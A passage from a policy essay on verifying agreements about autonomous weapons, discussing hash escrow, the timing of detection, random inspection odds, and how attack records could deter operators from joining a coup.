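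Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A court or parliamentary office could also hold the hashes for every attack by its own country's forces and ask for the original recordings the next day instead of a year later.

### How long the response can wait

Gubrud argues that the chance of exposure would be enough to deter states. That depends partly on how soon a violation would benefit the violator. Mittelsteadt cites a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. A state that secretly equips its army with autonomous drones needs years to build, test and deploy them, so evidence that arrives after a year may still give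 other states time to impose sanctions or build up their own defences.

A leader who turns weapons on a parliament may need only an evening to seize power. If South Korea's six-hour martial law in 2024 had succeeded, inspectors reporting a year later would have had to report to a government appointed by the people they were accusing. That government would also have held the black boxes and could have refused to hand over the original records. The inspectors would then have had only hashes, which prove only that some record once existed.

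Random checks are also better at finding a practice than a single crime. Suppose a force records 10,000 attacks, inspectors request the originals of 300 at random, and they recognise every violation they see. If v of the attacks were violations,

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.97ᵛ.

Random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation if there are 100, a 26 percent chance if there are ten, and a 3 percent chance if there is only one. An attack on a parliament would hardly need a random check to be discovered, but people would then dispute who ordered it, and those who could say might be in power.

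Domestic approvers therefore need something that stops the weapon. Records can help with this if new permissions depend on them. For example, approvers could refuse to renew a drone's allowance of attacks until it had returned and they had checked its log. This would work without a radio link, because someone could read the log at the base, but it wouldn't prevent the first misuse.

### Deterring the people who carry out orders

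Leaders attempting a coup may not worry much about records, because they can suppress the evidence if they win and will probably face punishment anyway if they lose. But their subordinates, such as operators and technicians, might escape notice after a failed coup unless a record identifies them.

Suppose an operator thinks the coup has an even chance of failing. Without records, investigators might identify the operator in 20 percent of failed coups, so the risk of punishment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. If a record linked to the operator's personal key raises that share to 90 percent, the risk becomes 45 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a check that comes too late to stop an attack can still affect the decision to take part. The operator has to believe beforehand that the record will survive, which is a good reason to keep copies, not just hashes, outside the leader's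 control.

Gubrud and Altmann would strengthen this effect by having each country's law make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and reporting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers agreements on civilian as well as military AI, predicts that whistleblowers will be a key part of verification because they can report what technical checks don't cover. For instance, a technician could report that the unit had disconnected its antennas, whereas a log would show only that the link was silent.

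This deterrent weakens as the weapons need fewer people. If each drone needs its own operator, there are many people to deter. But one officer might load the same approval onto a thousand drones, and a leader could choose a loyal officer or promise the officer a pardon. Records should therefore also identify everyone who signs approvals, changes software or loads the weapons.

Records could also be used against the people they are meant to encourage. A video of the operator's hands shows who refused to fire as well as who fired, so a leader who wins and controls the black boxes could use it to identify and punish those who refused. The station could encrypt each record as it is made, so that opening it requires a key held by a court or by someone abroad.
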